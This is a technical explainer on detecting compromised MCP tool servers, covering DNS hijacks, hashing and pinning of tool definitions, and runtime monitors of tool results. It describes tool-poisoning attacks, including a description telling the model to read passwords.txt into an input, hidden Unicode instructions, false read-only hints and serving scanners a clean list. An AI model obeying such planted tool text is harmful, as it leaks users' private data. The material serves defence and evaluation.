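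The researchers then dropped cases where the two networks belonged to the same organisation or the machines were in the same country. They also required a trusted certificate for a name containing a word such as "mail", "login" or "api", unless the domain was otherwise extremely stable. This left 8,143 domains.

For these, the researchers checked the certificate logs and passive DNS, a record of DNS answers collected by sensors around the internet. Only 1,256 were worth examining by hand. In 28 cases, the DNS records had briefly changed at about the time a new certificate appeared, or there was equally strong evidence of a hijack. The researchers searched for other domains that had used the same attackers' machines or name servers and found 13 more, bringing the total to 41. They classed another 24 domains as targeted but had no evidence that those hijacks had gone ahead.

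No complete list of real hijacks existed to check these results against. But the attackers' addresses in 33 of the 41 cases matched those from Sea Turtle, a hijacking campaign that security companies had already documented, and published articles confirmed 28 of those 33 domains as victims. Most of the 41 are therefore probably real. The matches are much weaker evidence of how many hijacks the method missed, and the researchers call their total a lower bound, "perhaps a severe one".

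The researchers' method could easily miss a hijack of the weather server, because the name `weather.example.com` contains none of the words on their list. It would also miss a hijacker who rented a machine in the same country.

The Foreign Ministry of Kyrgyzstan was one of the victims, and its case shows how the signals fit together:

| Date | What changed for `mail.mfa.gov.kg` |
|---|---|
| Before 20 December 2020 | Name servers `ns1.infocom.kg` and `ns2.infocom.kg`; machines on a Kyrgyz network |
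| 20 December | Name servers become `ns1.kg-infocom.ru` and `ns2.kg-infocom.ru` |
| 21 December | Let's Encrypt issues a certificate for the mail server's name |
| 22 December | A scan finds the certificate on a machine in Russia, on a network the ministry had not used |
| 12 January 2021 | The redirection ends |

The attackers chose name servers whose names looked like the real ones, which might fool a person reading the records but not a program comparing them. Anyone checking the name servers every few minutes could have detected the change two days before the weekly scan found the machine.

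This hijack was unusually long. Attackers generally redirected a domain for less than a day at a time, and for 51% of the hijacked domains, passive DNS recorded the redirection on one day at most. Daily copies of the top-level domains' records were even less useful. The researchers had such copies for three victims, and two of the hijacks didn't appear in them.

### Catching a hijack while it happens

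How often a monitor checks therefore matters as much as what it checks. If a hijack lasts one hour, a daily lookup at a random time has about a 4% chance (1 in 24) of catching it. A monitor that checks every ten minutes will almost certainly catch it, provided it queries the authoritative name servers rather than a resolver that may still hold the old answer.

Akiwate and colleagues suggest that whenever a new certificate appears in the logs, a program should immediately look up the domain's DNS records and compare them with its past records. This would concentrate checks on the moments when a hijacker has to act, but it would miss a hijacker who already had a valid certificate.

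Unit 42 runs a live detector that processed 29 billion DNS records it had never seen before between March and September 2024. Simple filters cut these to 583 million candidates, mainly by removing records for new hostnames, which have no history to compare with.

The detector then calculated 74 features for each candidate, such as whether the domain had ever used an address in that country. A machine-learning model trained on known hijacks and ordinary records used these features to estimate the probability of a hijack.

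For the records that still looked suspicious, the detector checked whether the domain had recently changed hands and visited the website at both the old and new addresses. If the pages or the certificates were identical, it dismissed the alarm. This left 6,729 hijacks, about 38 a day, and a newer version detects them in around ten minutes. The figures are the company's own, and its article doesn't estimate how many hijacks the detector missed.

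Comparing what the old and new addresses return works well against vandals and gambling sites, which replace the page, but it could fail badly for a tool server. A hijacker who forwards every request to the real weather server will return the same tool list and forecasts, so the comparison would not detect the hijack.

### The weather server before and after a takeover

Suppose a monitor stored the weather server's details on the day the user approved it. The table compares those details with the server's details in two later scenarios. In the first, Example Weather moves to a new hosting company. In the second, an intruder uses Example Weather's registrar account to hijack the domain for an afternoon. The network numbers are made up.

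| What the monitor stores | At approval | After an honest move | During the hijack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostname in the registry | `weather.example.com` | Same | Same |
| Name server | `ns1.dns-provider.example` | Same | `ns1.provider-dns.example` |
| CNAME | `weather-app.hosting.example` | `weather.newhost.example` | None |
| IP address | 192.0.2.1 | 198.51.100.7 | 203.0.113.50 |
| Network operator | AS64500 | AS64501 | AS64502 |
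| Domain registered | 2019 | 2019 | 2019 |
| Certificate | Let's Encrypt | New, from Let's Encrypt | New, from Let's Encrypt |
| The next day | | New records remain | Old records return |

A monitor that watched only the IP address, the network operator and the certificate would raise the same alarm in both cases. The name server distinguishes the two cases, and so does the return of the old records. But the old records return only when the hijack is over, and by then the intruder may have collected several hours' worth of access tokens. A monitor that has to act at once must therefore look for a change of name server followed soon after by a new certificate.

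The hijack would be harder to detect if the intruder broke into the DNS provider's account instead. They could leave the name server alone and change only the CNAME, pointing it to a host at an ordinary cloud company. While the hijack lasted, it would match the honest move in every row. The monitor could still stop the client from sending tokens until someone had asked Example Weather whether it had changed hosts. It would be better to ask by telephone, since the intruder may also be able to redirect the domain's email.

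If the intruder also forwards each request to the old machine at 192.0.2.1, the DNS records and the certificate log would be almost the only places where an outsider could notice the hijack.

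## How is a changed tool list detected?

An owner can rewrite a tool's description without changing the server's DNS records or certificates, and the client receives the new text the next time it fetches the tool list. Detecting the change requires a record of what the user approved. The official registry can't supply that record because it doesn't store tool definitions. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) compared 37,160 pairs of successive registry versions and could measure changes to servers' descriptions, packages and addresses, but not to their tools.

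The record therefore has to come from the live server. The usual method is pinning, in which software stores a fingerprint of each tool definition at approval and compares every later version with it.

### From a tool list to a fingerprint

The procedure has seven steps:

1. Fetch the complete list. A server can split a long list into pages, and if the tools change between two page requests, the client may get duplicates or gaps, according to Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026). A monitor should therefore start from the first page every time.
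2. Reject the list if two tools have the same name. The 40-line checker that Spinov, in *MCP Tool Drift*, published stores hashes by tool name, so the second tool overwrites the first and only one gets checked.
3. Put each definition into a canonical form, so that the same content always produces the same text. In the simplest version, this means sorting the keys alphabetically and removing the spaces between them.
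4. Compute the SHA-256 hash of that text. The result is a string of 64 hexadecimal digits, and changing a single letter of the text gives a completely different one.
5. When the user approves the server, store each hash under the server's address and the tool's name. Store the full definition too, since a hash can't show what changed.
6. On every later fetch, repeat the first four steps and compare. Each tool is unchanged, changed, new or missing.
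7. Withhold any new or changed tool from the model, show a person the difference, and replace the stored hash only if that person approves. The client has to withhold the definition as well as block calls, because a poisoned description can work as soon as the model reads it.

For the forecast tool, step 3 gives this single line of text, which we have wrapped to fit:

```
{"description":"Get weather forecast for a location.",
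"inputSchema":{"properties":{"latitude":{"type":"number"},
"longitude":{"type":"number"}},"required":["latitude","longitude"],
"type":"object"},"name":"get_forecast"}
```

Sorting the keys isn't quite enough, because the order of the names in the `required` list has no meaning either. A careful program sorts those names too. Spinov's checker doesn't, so it would raise a false alarm if the weather server put longitude before latitude.

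Most pinning tools use "trust on first use", which means they treat the first approved version as good. If Example Weather's description had already contained a hidden instruction when it was approved, later checks would have treated that instruction as part of the good version and not flagged it.

### Four changes to the weather server

Suppose the user has approved the weather server and Example Weather then makes four changes, one at a time.

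First, the server starts returning `get_forecast` before `get_alerts`. The specification has recommended a fixed order since July 2026 but doesn't require one. The monitor hashes each tool separately, and neither hash has changed, so it raises no alarm. A monitor that hashed the whole list as one piece of text would have raised a false alarm.

Next, Example Weather corrects the misspelling "wether" in the description of `get_alerts`. The hash changes, so the client withholds the tool. The user sees one added letter and approves the new version within seconds. This was a false alarm, but the client couldn't tell from the hash alone because a hash doesn't show how large a change is.

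Suppose a forecast tool adds a required input, `units`, which accepts any text. Calls without it now fail. The user sees the change, assumes it means Celsius or Fahrenheit, and approves it. Adding an input named `email_address` would change the definition in the same way, so the decision depends on someone reading the name.

Finally, the description of `get_forecast` gains a sentence telling the model to read `passwords.txt` first and put its contents in `units`. The hash changes again, and this time the user should refuse the change. The attack depends partly on the previous change, because a valid call could not have carried the file's contents if `units` had accepted only "metric" and "imperial".

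An attacker can hide instructions from a user reviewing a changed tool list by writing them in Unicode characters that the approval window doesn't display. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) examines this technique. The hash would change, but the user might see the same words in both versions and approve the change. A good review screen replaces invisible characters with visible codes.

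### What the hash has to cover

There is no standard way to fingerprint a tool. *Tool fingerprinting*, part of the documentation for the server-building kit FastMCP, leaves the choice of fields to the user. Its basic recipe covers a tool's name, version and input schema, which is enough to detect an update that breaks existing calls but would miss a poisoned description.

The developer jkelly-dev1, in *hardened-mcp-server*, measured how much the choice matters, using eight hostile changes that a monitor should catch and three harmless ones that it should ignore. The project tried 20 combinations of fields and canonical forms. These four used the same canonical form, with sorted keys and resolved internal references:

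| What the hash covers | Hostile changes caught (of 8) | False alarms (of 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Name | 0 | 0 |
| Name and description | 2 | 1 |
| Every field the protocol defines | 6 | 1 |
| The whole definition as received | 7 | 1 |

The developer chose all eleven changes, so the numbers don't estimate how many real attacks each method would catch. They do show where a hash of the description misses changes. Five of the hostile changes were in places that a typical approval window doesn't show.

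One of them used `x-mcp-header`, which the July 2026 revision introduced. If a server adds this marker to an input, the client copies the input's value into an HTTP header, where proxies along the route can read it. The specification advises developers not to mark passwords or tokens this way, but a hostile owner can ignore the advice and leak them without any change in the model's behaviour.

A changed tool list can also include a changed behaviour hint. A client may skip its confirmation prompt for a tool with `readOnlyHint: true`, according to the Model Context Protocol project's blog post on annotations. A server owner who falsely relabels a tool that deletes files as read-only could therefore remove the user's chance to stop the deletion.

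Many checkers, including Spinov's, hash each tool's name, description and input schema. jkelly-dev1 didn't test that combination, but going through the eight changes field by field suggests that hashing those three fields would catch four of them. It would miss the altered hint, a misleading display title and an instruction hidden in a field that the protocol doesn't define.

The official Python kit discards unknown fields when it reads a tool list, so a hash of the kit's output doesn't cover them. To detect changes in those fields, a program has to hash the message as it arrived.

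The hash should cover the output schema too, since an application may pass the schema's text to the model. Server instructions, which describe how the model should use the server as a whole, need a separate hash because they don't belong to any one tool.

When converting a tool list to canonical form, some programs also remove invisible characters and collapse repeated spaces, so that reflowing a paragraph doesn't raise an alarm. In jkelly-dev1's test, this eliminated the last false alarm but caused the check to miss an attack that used invisible characters to display a description in a different order from the one the model reads.

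None of the 20 combinations caught the eighth hostile change. The approved input schema linked to a document elsewhere on the web, and the attacker edited that document, so the definition itself stayed byte-identical. A monitor can refuse definitions with such links, or download the linked document and hash it as well.

Even a complete hash does not cover the code behind the tool. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) gives a non-malicious example, in which two releases of the reference server for Git handled the same call differently although the relevant definition was the same in both.

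### When approval is tied to a name

*CVE-2025-54136* (Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu, 2025) describes a flaw in the coding assistant Cursor, which did not store a fingerprint of the tool servers a user had approved. Cursor read a project's tool servers from a configuration file, where each entry had a name and a command that started the server on the user's machine. It asked for approval once and recorded it under the name alone, so it could not detect a later change to the command.

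An attacker who could edit a shared project might add an entry with a harmless command, such as `echo`, which just prints text. After a colleague approved it, the attacker could keep the entry's name but replace the command with one that gave them remote control of the colleague's computer. Cursor ran the new command every time the colleague opened the project, without asking for approval again.

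The researchers, from the security company Check Point, reported the flaw on 16 July 2025. Cursor fixed it on 29 July in version 1.3, which prompts the user again after any change to an entry, even an added space. GCVE (2025), a public database of vulnerabilities, lists severity scores of 7.2 out of 10 from GitHub and 8.8 from the US National Vulnerability Database. The scores differ because GitHub assumed that the attacker would need more privileges.

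This flaw concerned the command for a local server, so hashing tool definitions would not have caught it. Herkos' *Rug-pull after approval* acknowledges this limit in its own scanner, which compares only tool descriptions. For a remote server, the equivalent would be a new web address under an old name, so the client should pin the address along with the tools.

It also shouldn't identify a server by the name the server reports for itself. jkelly-dev1 set up a second server that copied the first one's name and an approved tool definition. The copy was accepted when the pin was stored under the reported name, since every byte matched, but not when it was stored under the command the user had configured. For a remote server, the configured address can be used in place of the command.

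### Which changes deserve the most suspicion?

All changes to a definition look alike to a hash, so a person or another program has to decide which ones matter. The ranking below is a judgement of how much harm each kind of change could do, from most to least:

| Change | Example | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Text asks the model for something outside the tool's job | A forecast tool asks for a private file | It can work without any call to the tool |
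| New or wider input controls where data goes or what the tool acts on | `callback_url` | Results could go to a stranger |
| The tool starts accepting inputs that its schema doesn't list | A closed schema becomes open | Unreviewed data can pass without another schema change |
| A hint now marks the tool as read-only | A deletion tool becomes "read-only" | The client may stop asking for confirmation |
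| New tool | `get_air_quality` | Nobody has approved it |
| New input filters or formats the answer | `units` with two allowed values | It can carry little information |
| Rewording with no new request | A corrected typo | Usually harmless |
| Tighter limits | Latitude between −90 and 90 | The tool accepts less than before |

The second and third rows draw on *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026), which compared 604 releases of 39 public server packages. It found at least 76 cases in which an existing tool gained or widened an input that affects what the tool acts on, where data goes or how the tool runs. In version 0.1.35 of Desktop Commander, for example, the tool for running commands gained a `shell` input, which lets the agent choose the program that interprets them. Every old call still worked, so the release would have passed an ordinary compatibility test.

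These were ordinary releases of public software, so even a change near the top of the table can have an innocent explanation.

Ameur and colleagues propose asking the user for approval again only when a new schema allows something the old one didn't. Over the releases they studied, this would have required 645 new approvals for existing tools. Asking whenever a hash of the input schema changed would have required 1,197, and including descriptions in the hash would have raised that to 2,004.

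The drawback of this saving is that their rule ignores changes to descriptions, where poisoned text usually goes. It also requires new approval if a tool loses its read-only hint, but not if a tool gains one. That makes sense for an honest server whose tool has become more dangerous, but a hostile owner would add the hint instead. Their rule could be used to select which schema changes a person should review, alongside a separate check of the text and hints.

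### Honest reasons for a changed list

Most servers change because their owners improve them. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) studied successive versions of 515 servers and sorted the changes into patterns, including rewritten descriptions, added tools, and inputs that switched between optional and required. Developers often combined several of these changes in one release, so the same update could contain a harmless new feature and a suspicious sentence.

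Changing a tool's default to a safer one also changes the tool's definition. In version 1.3 of GitHub's tool server, a request that gave only a name created a public repository. In version 1.4, the same request creates a private one. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* confirmed this by running both versions. If GitHub went back to version 1.3, an agent relying on the new default would publish its code by accident. A monitor should therefore flag a changed default even if the inputs are otherwise the same.

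A change in the user's permissions is another innocent cause. A customer who upgrades from a free plan, for example, might see five new tools at once. The monitor should keep a separate record for each account and set of permissions, or it will report differences between customers' lists as changes.

A network fault may also change a tool list. The security scanner *mcpsafe* detected a tool description that grew between two calls to a live Cloudflare server. Its documentation attributes this to Cloudflare's delivery network cutting the text short rather than to a deliberate rug pull. Fetching the list again before raising an alarm would help rule out such faults, though the client should withhold the changed tool in the meantime.

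### How the client learns of a change

Pinning works only when the client fetches the list. The protocol has two ways to prompt a new fetch, and both depend on information from the server.

One way to detect a changed tool list is through a notice from the server. A server can declare an optional capability called `listChanged` to indicate that it will announce changes to its tools. A server that declares it should send these notices but isn't strictly required to.

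The July 2026 revision changed how servers send these notices. According to Model Context Protocol's *Subscriptions* (2026), the client opens a long-lived stream with a `subscriptions/listen` request and sets `toolsListChanged` to true. The server's first message on the stream lists the kinds of notice it will send. If `toolsListChanged` is missing from that message, the client will not receive notices of tool list changes and has to check the list itself.

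Model Context Protocol's *Subscribe to changes* explains that, under the new revision, a client receives change notices only if it has opened a stream. When the tools change, the server sends `notifications/tools/list_changed` on that stream, and the client fetches the list again. The revision also removed the mechanism for redelivering messages after a connection breaks, so a client that reconnects should fetch the list at once in case it missed a notice.

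An expired cache lifetime also prompts the client to fetch the tool list again. Since July 2026 every tool list has had to include `ttlMs`, the number of milliseconds for which the client may treat the list as fresh. If the value is 300,000, the client can reuse its copy for five minutes. After that, it should fetch a new one the next time it needs the list. A change notice cancels any remaining time.

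The lifetime is only an estimate, since the server can change its tools before the lifetime expires. It is also not meant as a polling schedule. Clients that poll must vary the interval and slow down after failures, so that thousands of them don't contact a server at the same moment.

The revision also forbids a server's tool list from varying between connections. If the same account gets two different lists a second apart, that now suggests a fault, an update in progress or an attempt to treat some requests differently. Older servers remain, and *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision* (2026) notes that the versioning rules set no date for retiring the earlier protocol, so a monitor has to handle both versions.

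A hostile owner can ignore these rules. The server can declare that it sends change notices and never send them, or set a lifetime of a day. Model Context Protocol's *TTL for list results*, the proposal that introduced the lifetimes, says that a malicious server could set an excessive value, but calls the risk minimal because clients can ignore the value.

jkelly-dev1 simulated a server that changed a tool after winning the client's trust. The client made a decision every 30 seconds, 12 times in all, and the server set the lifetime to five minutes:

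| When the client fetches a new list | Time until detection | Decisions made before detection, after the change |
|---|---|---|
| When the server's lifetime runs out | 300 seconds | 9 |
| After 60 seconds at most | 60 seconds | 1 |
| Before every call | 30 seconds | 0 |

A client that uses the cache lifetime set by the server lets the server control how long a change goes unnoticed, up to the 24-hour limit in the official software kit. While the client uses its old copy of the tool list, the model reads the old, harmless description, so newly poisoned text can't affect it. But if the owner changed the code and the definition together, the client keeps sending data to the altered tool without the warning that fetching the new list would have provided.

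Fetching the list before every call closes most of this gap. For the weather server, which has two tools, this adds one small request per call. For a server with hundreds of tools, it may be more practical to reuse a fetched list for up to a minute or so.

### Three pinning tools

mcp-scan, mcp-context-protector and mcp-watch all check for changed tools, but they differ in what they compare and when:

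| Tool | What it compares | When it checks | After a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| mcp-scan | Descriptions | When it scans the machine | Reports the change |
| mcp-context-protector | Server instructions, descriptions and input schemas | At connection, and after a change notice | Blocks the tool, or the whole server if the instructions changed |
| mcp-watch | Names, descriptions and input schemas | On command or at a set interval | Raises an alert and recommends disconnecting |

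Invariant Labs created mcp-scan. According to Rubinlake's *Agent Scan Assess*, the mcp-scan package now just installs its successor, Snyk Agent Scan. Documentation from Snyk, a security company, lists detecting changed tools "via hashing" as a feature of Agent Scan but doesn't specify which fields the scanner hashes. The scanner can run on command or at regular intervals in the background.

The security company Trail of Bits built mcp-context-protector, a program that sits between the client and the server. The company's *We built the security layer MCP always needed* (2025) explains that the program hides a changed tool from the AI application until the user approves it. The program ignores the order of tools and inputs, so the reordered weather list would not trigger an alarm.

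The documentation for Trail of Bits' *mcp-context-protector* describes checks only when a connection opens and when a change notice arrives. A hostile server that sends no notice could therefore avoid a check until the next connection. Under the July 2026 revision, the program would also have to open a subscription stream to receive any notices.

mcp-watch, from the company OpenSyber, doesn't depend on notices. Its sample settings fetch the list every five minutes. The documentation shows a weather tool whose fingerprint is the same on Monday and Wednesday but different on Sunday, after its description has gained a false system instruction.

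The program labels any rewritten description a suspicious injection, so even correcting the typo "wether" would get its most alarming label. If only the input schema changes, it labels the change a "version bump", even though the new input might be `callback_url`. The free version also deletes fingerprints after seven days. A user who didn't run it for two weeks would presumably get a new baseline that included any changes an attacker had made in the meantime.

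Neither mcp-context-protector nor mcp-watch compares behaviour hints, according to their documentation, so a deletion tool newly labelled read-only would pass both.

Frequent legitimate updates are a problem for all three. Trail of Bits warns that users who see too many alerts may miss a real attack or turn the protection off, and suggests that organisations have security engineers review changes centrally.

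mcp-watch and Snyk's scanner also fetch their own copies of the list. Under the July 2026 revision, programs are supposed to identify themselves in each request, which could help a hostile server recognise a scanner and send it the approved list while sending the agent a poisoned one. mcp-context-protector avoids this problem because the list it checks is the one it passes on to the agent.

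## Which changes in behaviour suggest a compromise?

If an intruder changes only the code behind a tool, the remaining evidence is what the server returns, how quickly and reliably it responds, and what the agent does next.

To recognise a change, a monitor needs a baseline, a record of how the server behaved while it was presumably honest. Each signal needs a different one:

| Signal | Baseline | Attack it could expose | Usual honest cause |
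|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to test queries | Answers saved at approval | Code that returns false values | New data or an updated library |
| Structure and size of results | Usual fields, record counts and sizes | Added instructions or missing warnings | A new release |
| Response time | Usual times, measured from one place | A hijacker forwarding requests | Heavy load or a slow data source |
| Error rate | Usual share of failed calls | An impostor without the original accounts or data | An outage or an expired token |
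| Links and instructions in results | Domains and kinds of text seen before | Text meant to steer the model | New help pages |
| Data requested | Inputs that each task normally needs | Collection of private data | A new feature |
| Order of tool calls | Tools that usually follow one another | An agent tricked into sending out a private file | A new kind of task |

### Test queries with known answers

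A unit converter that turns 10 kilometres into 6.21 miles today should give the same answer next year. In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a monitor around questions whose answers should stay the same.

When a tool is approved, ProbeID sends it up to 512 valid inputs and saves the answers. Later it picks some of those inputs at random, sends them again and compares the answers, ignoring fields that always change, such as timestamps. If the answers differ too much, it refuses the tool. The choice of inputs has to be random and secret, because a server that could predict them could answer only those correctly.

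If altered code gives wrong answers to a fraction *f* of inputs, then *m* random queries will include at least one of those inputs with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)^*m*. If a server falsifies 5% of its answers, 8 queries have a 34% chance of exposing it and 60 queries have a 95% chance.

Real tools also vary for harmless reasons, and a monitor that allows for this will miss small changes. In one test, ProbeID's original thresholds accepted replacements for 14 of 22 tools when the replacements altered one answer in twenty, even when ProbeID used all its queries. Stricter thresholds rejected every replacement that differed by more than the tool's normal variation, but one of the stricter versions also rejected every legitimate update that changed the answers.

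Chen and colleagues then replaced the software behind four servers and gave an agent 16 tasks. Without ProbeID, 93 of the 1,476 calls they could check returned a wrong value, affecting 15 tasks. With ProbeID, 20 of 1,159 did, affecting nine tasks. The remaining wrong values came from two tools whose test queries did not trigger the altered behaviour. ProbeID refused no calls when the servers were unaltered. The agent scored full marks for task success in every run, so the wrong values could not be detected from that score.

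The researchers also measured how often benign tools change. They ran 16 published servers on their own machine, kept the versions fixed and repeated the same queries for eleven weeks. Seven of the 59 tools changed by more than their normal variation, with no sign of malicious activity. Three were weather tools whose answers changed with the weather. The answers from an Amazon documentation tool drifted until they no longer matched the saved ones at all. The other three tools changed after a reinstall, apparently because the same server version was installed with a different version of a library, whose error messages were worded differently.

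Saved answers are therefore a poor test for our weather server. A monitor could instead request the same forecast directly from the National Weather Service and compare the temperatures, but few services have a public source to check against.

Test queries can also be slow or unsafe. A full check makes up to 512 calls, which can take minutes if the remote tool is slow. If the tool sends email or deletes files, the monitor needs a test copy of the server, which a remote operator may not offer. No number of queries would expose a server that gives correct answers while secretly copying its inputs, as the backdoor in postmark-mcp could.

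### The size and structure of results

Suppose the results of `get_forecast` average 2.0 kB (about 2,000 characters), with a standard deviation (a measure of how much individual results vary) of 0.3 kB. A single result of 2.3 kB is unremarkable, because about one result in six is at least that large if the sizes follow a bell curve.

An average of 2.3 kB over 25 independent calls is much harder to explain by chance, because random variations mostly cancel out. The standard error, which measures how far an average of 25 calls typically strays from the true average, is 0.3 / √25 = 0.06 kB. The observed average is therefore 0.3 / 0.06 = 5 standard errors above normal. If nothing had changed, a rise that large would occur by chance about once in 3.5 million such samples.

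So something has almost certainly changed, but the higher average doesn't show what. An attacker may have added a 300-character instruction to every result, or Example Weather may have released a new version that adds 60 characters about humidity and wind to each of the five forecast periods. Either would raise the average by the same 0.3 kB. Collecting more calls would strengthen the evidence of a change but wouldn't distinguish between these causes, so someone has to read the new text.

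The calculation also assumes the calls are independent. If all 25 came during one storm, they might all return long warnings. With a correlation of 0.2 between every pair of calls, the standard error would be about 0.14 kB, and the same rise would be only about two standard errors.

Averages can also hide a rare attack. An attacker who added the instruction to one of the 25 results would raise the average by 12 characters, a fifth of a standard error. A monitor should therefore also check each result individually.

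In *TrustShiftProbe*, Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor called SHIELD, which learns a baseline from the first calls of a session. It then looks for results that are suddenly empty, fields that appear or vanish, and numbers, record counts or timings outside the earlier range. It can also use a language model to compare a new result with an old one, although the paper's main findings rely on the simpler checks.

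The test had 360 tasks in finance, navigation, web browsing and code repositories. In each, the server returned genuine results at first and tampered ones later. Across six models, attacks succeeded in 69.5% of the sessions in which the model received a tampered result. SHIELD reduced this to 42.7%.

SHIELD did best against attacks that changed the structure of a result. When the server removed safety notes, such as an instruction to keep a field private, SHIELD cut attack success from 90.8% to 43.1%. When the server returned genuine data about the wrong thing, attack success fell only from 90.6% to 74.0%. For example, if a user asked about Seattle and got a real forecast for Portland, the result would still have the usual fields and plausible temperatures.

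SHIELD also wrongly flagged 7.7% of honest calls, which could mean about one false alarm for every 13 honest calls an agent makes, though the researchers describe this rate as low.

A bigger limitation is that SHIELD learns a new baseline in every session. If an intruder took over the weather server overnight, the next morning's session would begin with hostile results, and SHIELD would learn those as normal. A monitor that kept its baseline between sessions could catch the takeover, but it would also raise false alarms after many legitimate updates. It would also need to verify the server's identity. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) warns that without this verification, an impostor can exploit a stored baseline.

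### Response times and errors

If a hijacker forwards requests to the real weather server, responses take longer. *Breaking the Protocol* (2026) reports median response times in a laboratory of 12.4 milliseconds for local connections and 23.7 milliseconds over HTTP. Forwarding through another continent could add 100 milliseconds or more, which would be noticeable compared with these times. Forwarding through a machine at the same hosting company might add only one or two milliseconds.

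Response times vary much more in real use than in the laboratory. `get_forecast` waits for two replies from the National Weather Service, so delays there could look like a hijack. Timing `tools/list` as well would help, because a server can probably return its tool list without contacting another service. If only `get_forecast` is slow, the weather service is the more likely cause.

Errors can also reveal an impostor. Someone who buys the lapsed domain `example.com` won't have the old account records, so their server might reject tokens that worked the day before. Mooney's *MCP security risks*, a guide for users of Datadog's monitoring software, recommends watching for sudden increases in error codes 401 (access refused) and 500 (server failure). But expired tokens and ordinary outages produce the same codes.

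An impostor could avoid these errors by accepting every token, so a monitor can send an invalid one as a test. Chen and colleagues tried this on a tool that should reveal a secret only to the holder of a valid token. Their check identified the impostor in all 30 trials, because the impostor answered requests that the real tool refused. The check would not catch a hijacker who forwards the invalid token to the real server and passes back the refusal.

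### Results that steer the agent

The output of `get_forecast` normally contains no web links, so a monitor can flag the first one that appears. The same rule would be useless for a web search tool, which constantly returns new links. Instructions would likewise be suspicious in a forecast but are common in programming documentation.

Pattern matching finds only the more obvious instructions. *MCP-Guard* (2025) reports that its pattern stage detected 38.89% of attacks and that 97.67% of its alarms were correct. These figures and the stage's overall accuracy of 74.55% imply that it wrongly flagged about 0.6% of harmless texts. Adding a neural network raised accuracy to 95.92%, with a delay of 49 milliseconds.

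Models already resist many instructions of this kind. In tests by Rostamzadeh and colleagues, tampered results that told the agent to fetch secrets unrelated to the tool's job succeeded at most 11.4% of the time against any model, even without SHIELD. Spreading the theft over several calls worked better against some models. It succeeded 54.8% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8 but never against GPT-5.

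A compromised server might also use its results to request data that the task doesn't need, such as the user's email address "to confirm the location". The agent can send this data only through the tool's existing inputs, so the risk is greatest for tools with a free-text input such as `query`. If a tool's queries normally follow a fixed pattern, a monitor can flag those that don't.

Sometimes each call looks normal and only the order is unusual. Shen and colleagues describe an attack from early 2025 in which criminals put malicious files in public GitHub repositories. When a developer's assistant read one, the text led it to use another tool to send out data from private repositories. For a user of the weather server, the equivalent would be a forecast followed by `read_file` and then `send_email`.

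An unusual sequence of tool calls can be legitimate, because people ask agents for new things, such as emailing a forecast along with a saved packing list. *LogNEO* (2026) reports a similar problem with a detector of unusual event sequences in the logs of a distributed file system. Of 50 false alarms inspected, 62% were rare but legitimate operations. Of 50 problems the detector missed, 71% involved abnormal values in events whose order was normal. A monitor of tool calls should therefore check their inputs and results as well as their sequence.

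### How well do runtime detectors work?

*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) measures how much the text of tool inputs and results helps detect attacks. Zavrak trained classifiers on recorded agent sessions, some of them attacked, and scored each classifier by the chance that it would rank a random attacked session above a random honest one. Guessing scores 0.5.

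A classifier that saw only the tool names, the length of each result and a short code derived from the inputs scored 0.64. With the text of the inputs and results, the same type of model scored 0.917, and a simpler one, XGBoost, scored 0.975. Information about the order of calls and the flow of data between them added little.

The text was less helpful when the attacker had changed only a tool's inputs. Replacing one file name with another, for example, barely alters the text. One of the models caught 36.8% of input-only attacks, compared with 86.9% when the attacker had changed both inputs and results.

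Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MCPShield*, took a broader approach. Their system makes mock calls before a server's first use, runs the server in an isolated environment that records its actions, and periodically reviews past calls. The table compares it with the other detectors:

| Study | Test data | Method | Detection | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 16 tasks with replaced tools | Test queries | Wrong values fell from 93 to 20 | None in the honest run |
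| Rostamzadeh and colleagues | 360 tasks with servers that turn hostile | Baseline of results | Attack success fell from 69.5% to 42.7% | 7.7% of calls |
| Zavrak, RAS-Eval data | 605 honest and 3,797 attacked sessions | XGBoost on text | 92.7% of attacked sessions | 7.1% of sessions |
| Zavrak, ATBench data | 502 honest and 497 attacked sessions | XGBoost on text | 64.3% of attacked sessions | 27.4% of sessions |
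| Zhou and colleagues | 76 malicious servers, plus honest ones | Mock calls, isolation and review | 95.30% of attacks stopped | 2.35% to 29.41% of servers, depending on the model |

Researchers built all of these attacks for tests. None of the four studies tested its detector on attacks against servers in everyday use, and Zavrak acknowledges that real attacks may look different. The eleven-week test by Chen and colleagues came closest to real conditions because it used published servers, but it contained no attacks. It is good evidence of how uncompromised tools change, but it doesn't measure how many real compromises a monitor would catch.

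The 95.30% in the last row is also less relevant to remote servers than it appears. Zhou and colleagues designed MCPShield for servers that users run themselves. Averaged over six models, it stopped about 90% of rug pulls, and roughly half of those detections came from the isolated environment. Users can't isolate a remote server this way, so they would lose those detections unless the other checks caught the same attacks.

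Synthetic tests can overstate a detector's performance in less obvious ways. When Zavrak let the same tasks appear in both the training and test data, the classifier's score without text rose from 0.64 to 0.898. It had apparently learned which tools went with which tasks rather than how to recognise attacks.

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, found similar problems when they audited their own detector, CASCADE, on 5,000 texts. Many of the texts sat inside fixed templates, and the template alone was enough to tell whether a text was an attack. Putting the same texts into these templates cut the false-positive rate from 21.2% to 3.2%.

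CASCADE can allow a text, block it or refer it to a person. It blocked 1.51% of harmless texts, and blocked or referred 11.70% of them. Either number could appear in a paper as the false-positive rate, but the higher one is closer to what a user would experience, since a referral also interrupts the work.

### What each side can log

The user's side can record every request and reply, but it can't see how the server produced the reply:

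| What happened | User's side | Server's operator |
|---|---|---|
| Tool name, inputs, result and response time | Yes | Yes |
| The agent's calls to other servers | Yes | No |
| The server's own outgoing connections | No | Yes |
| Files, programs and memory on the server | No | Yes |
| Requests from other customers | No | Yes |

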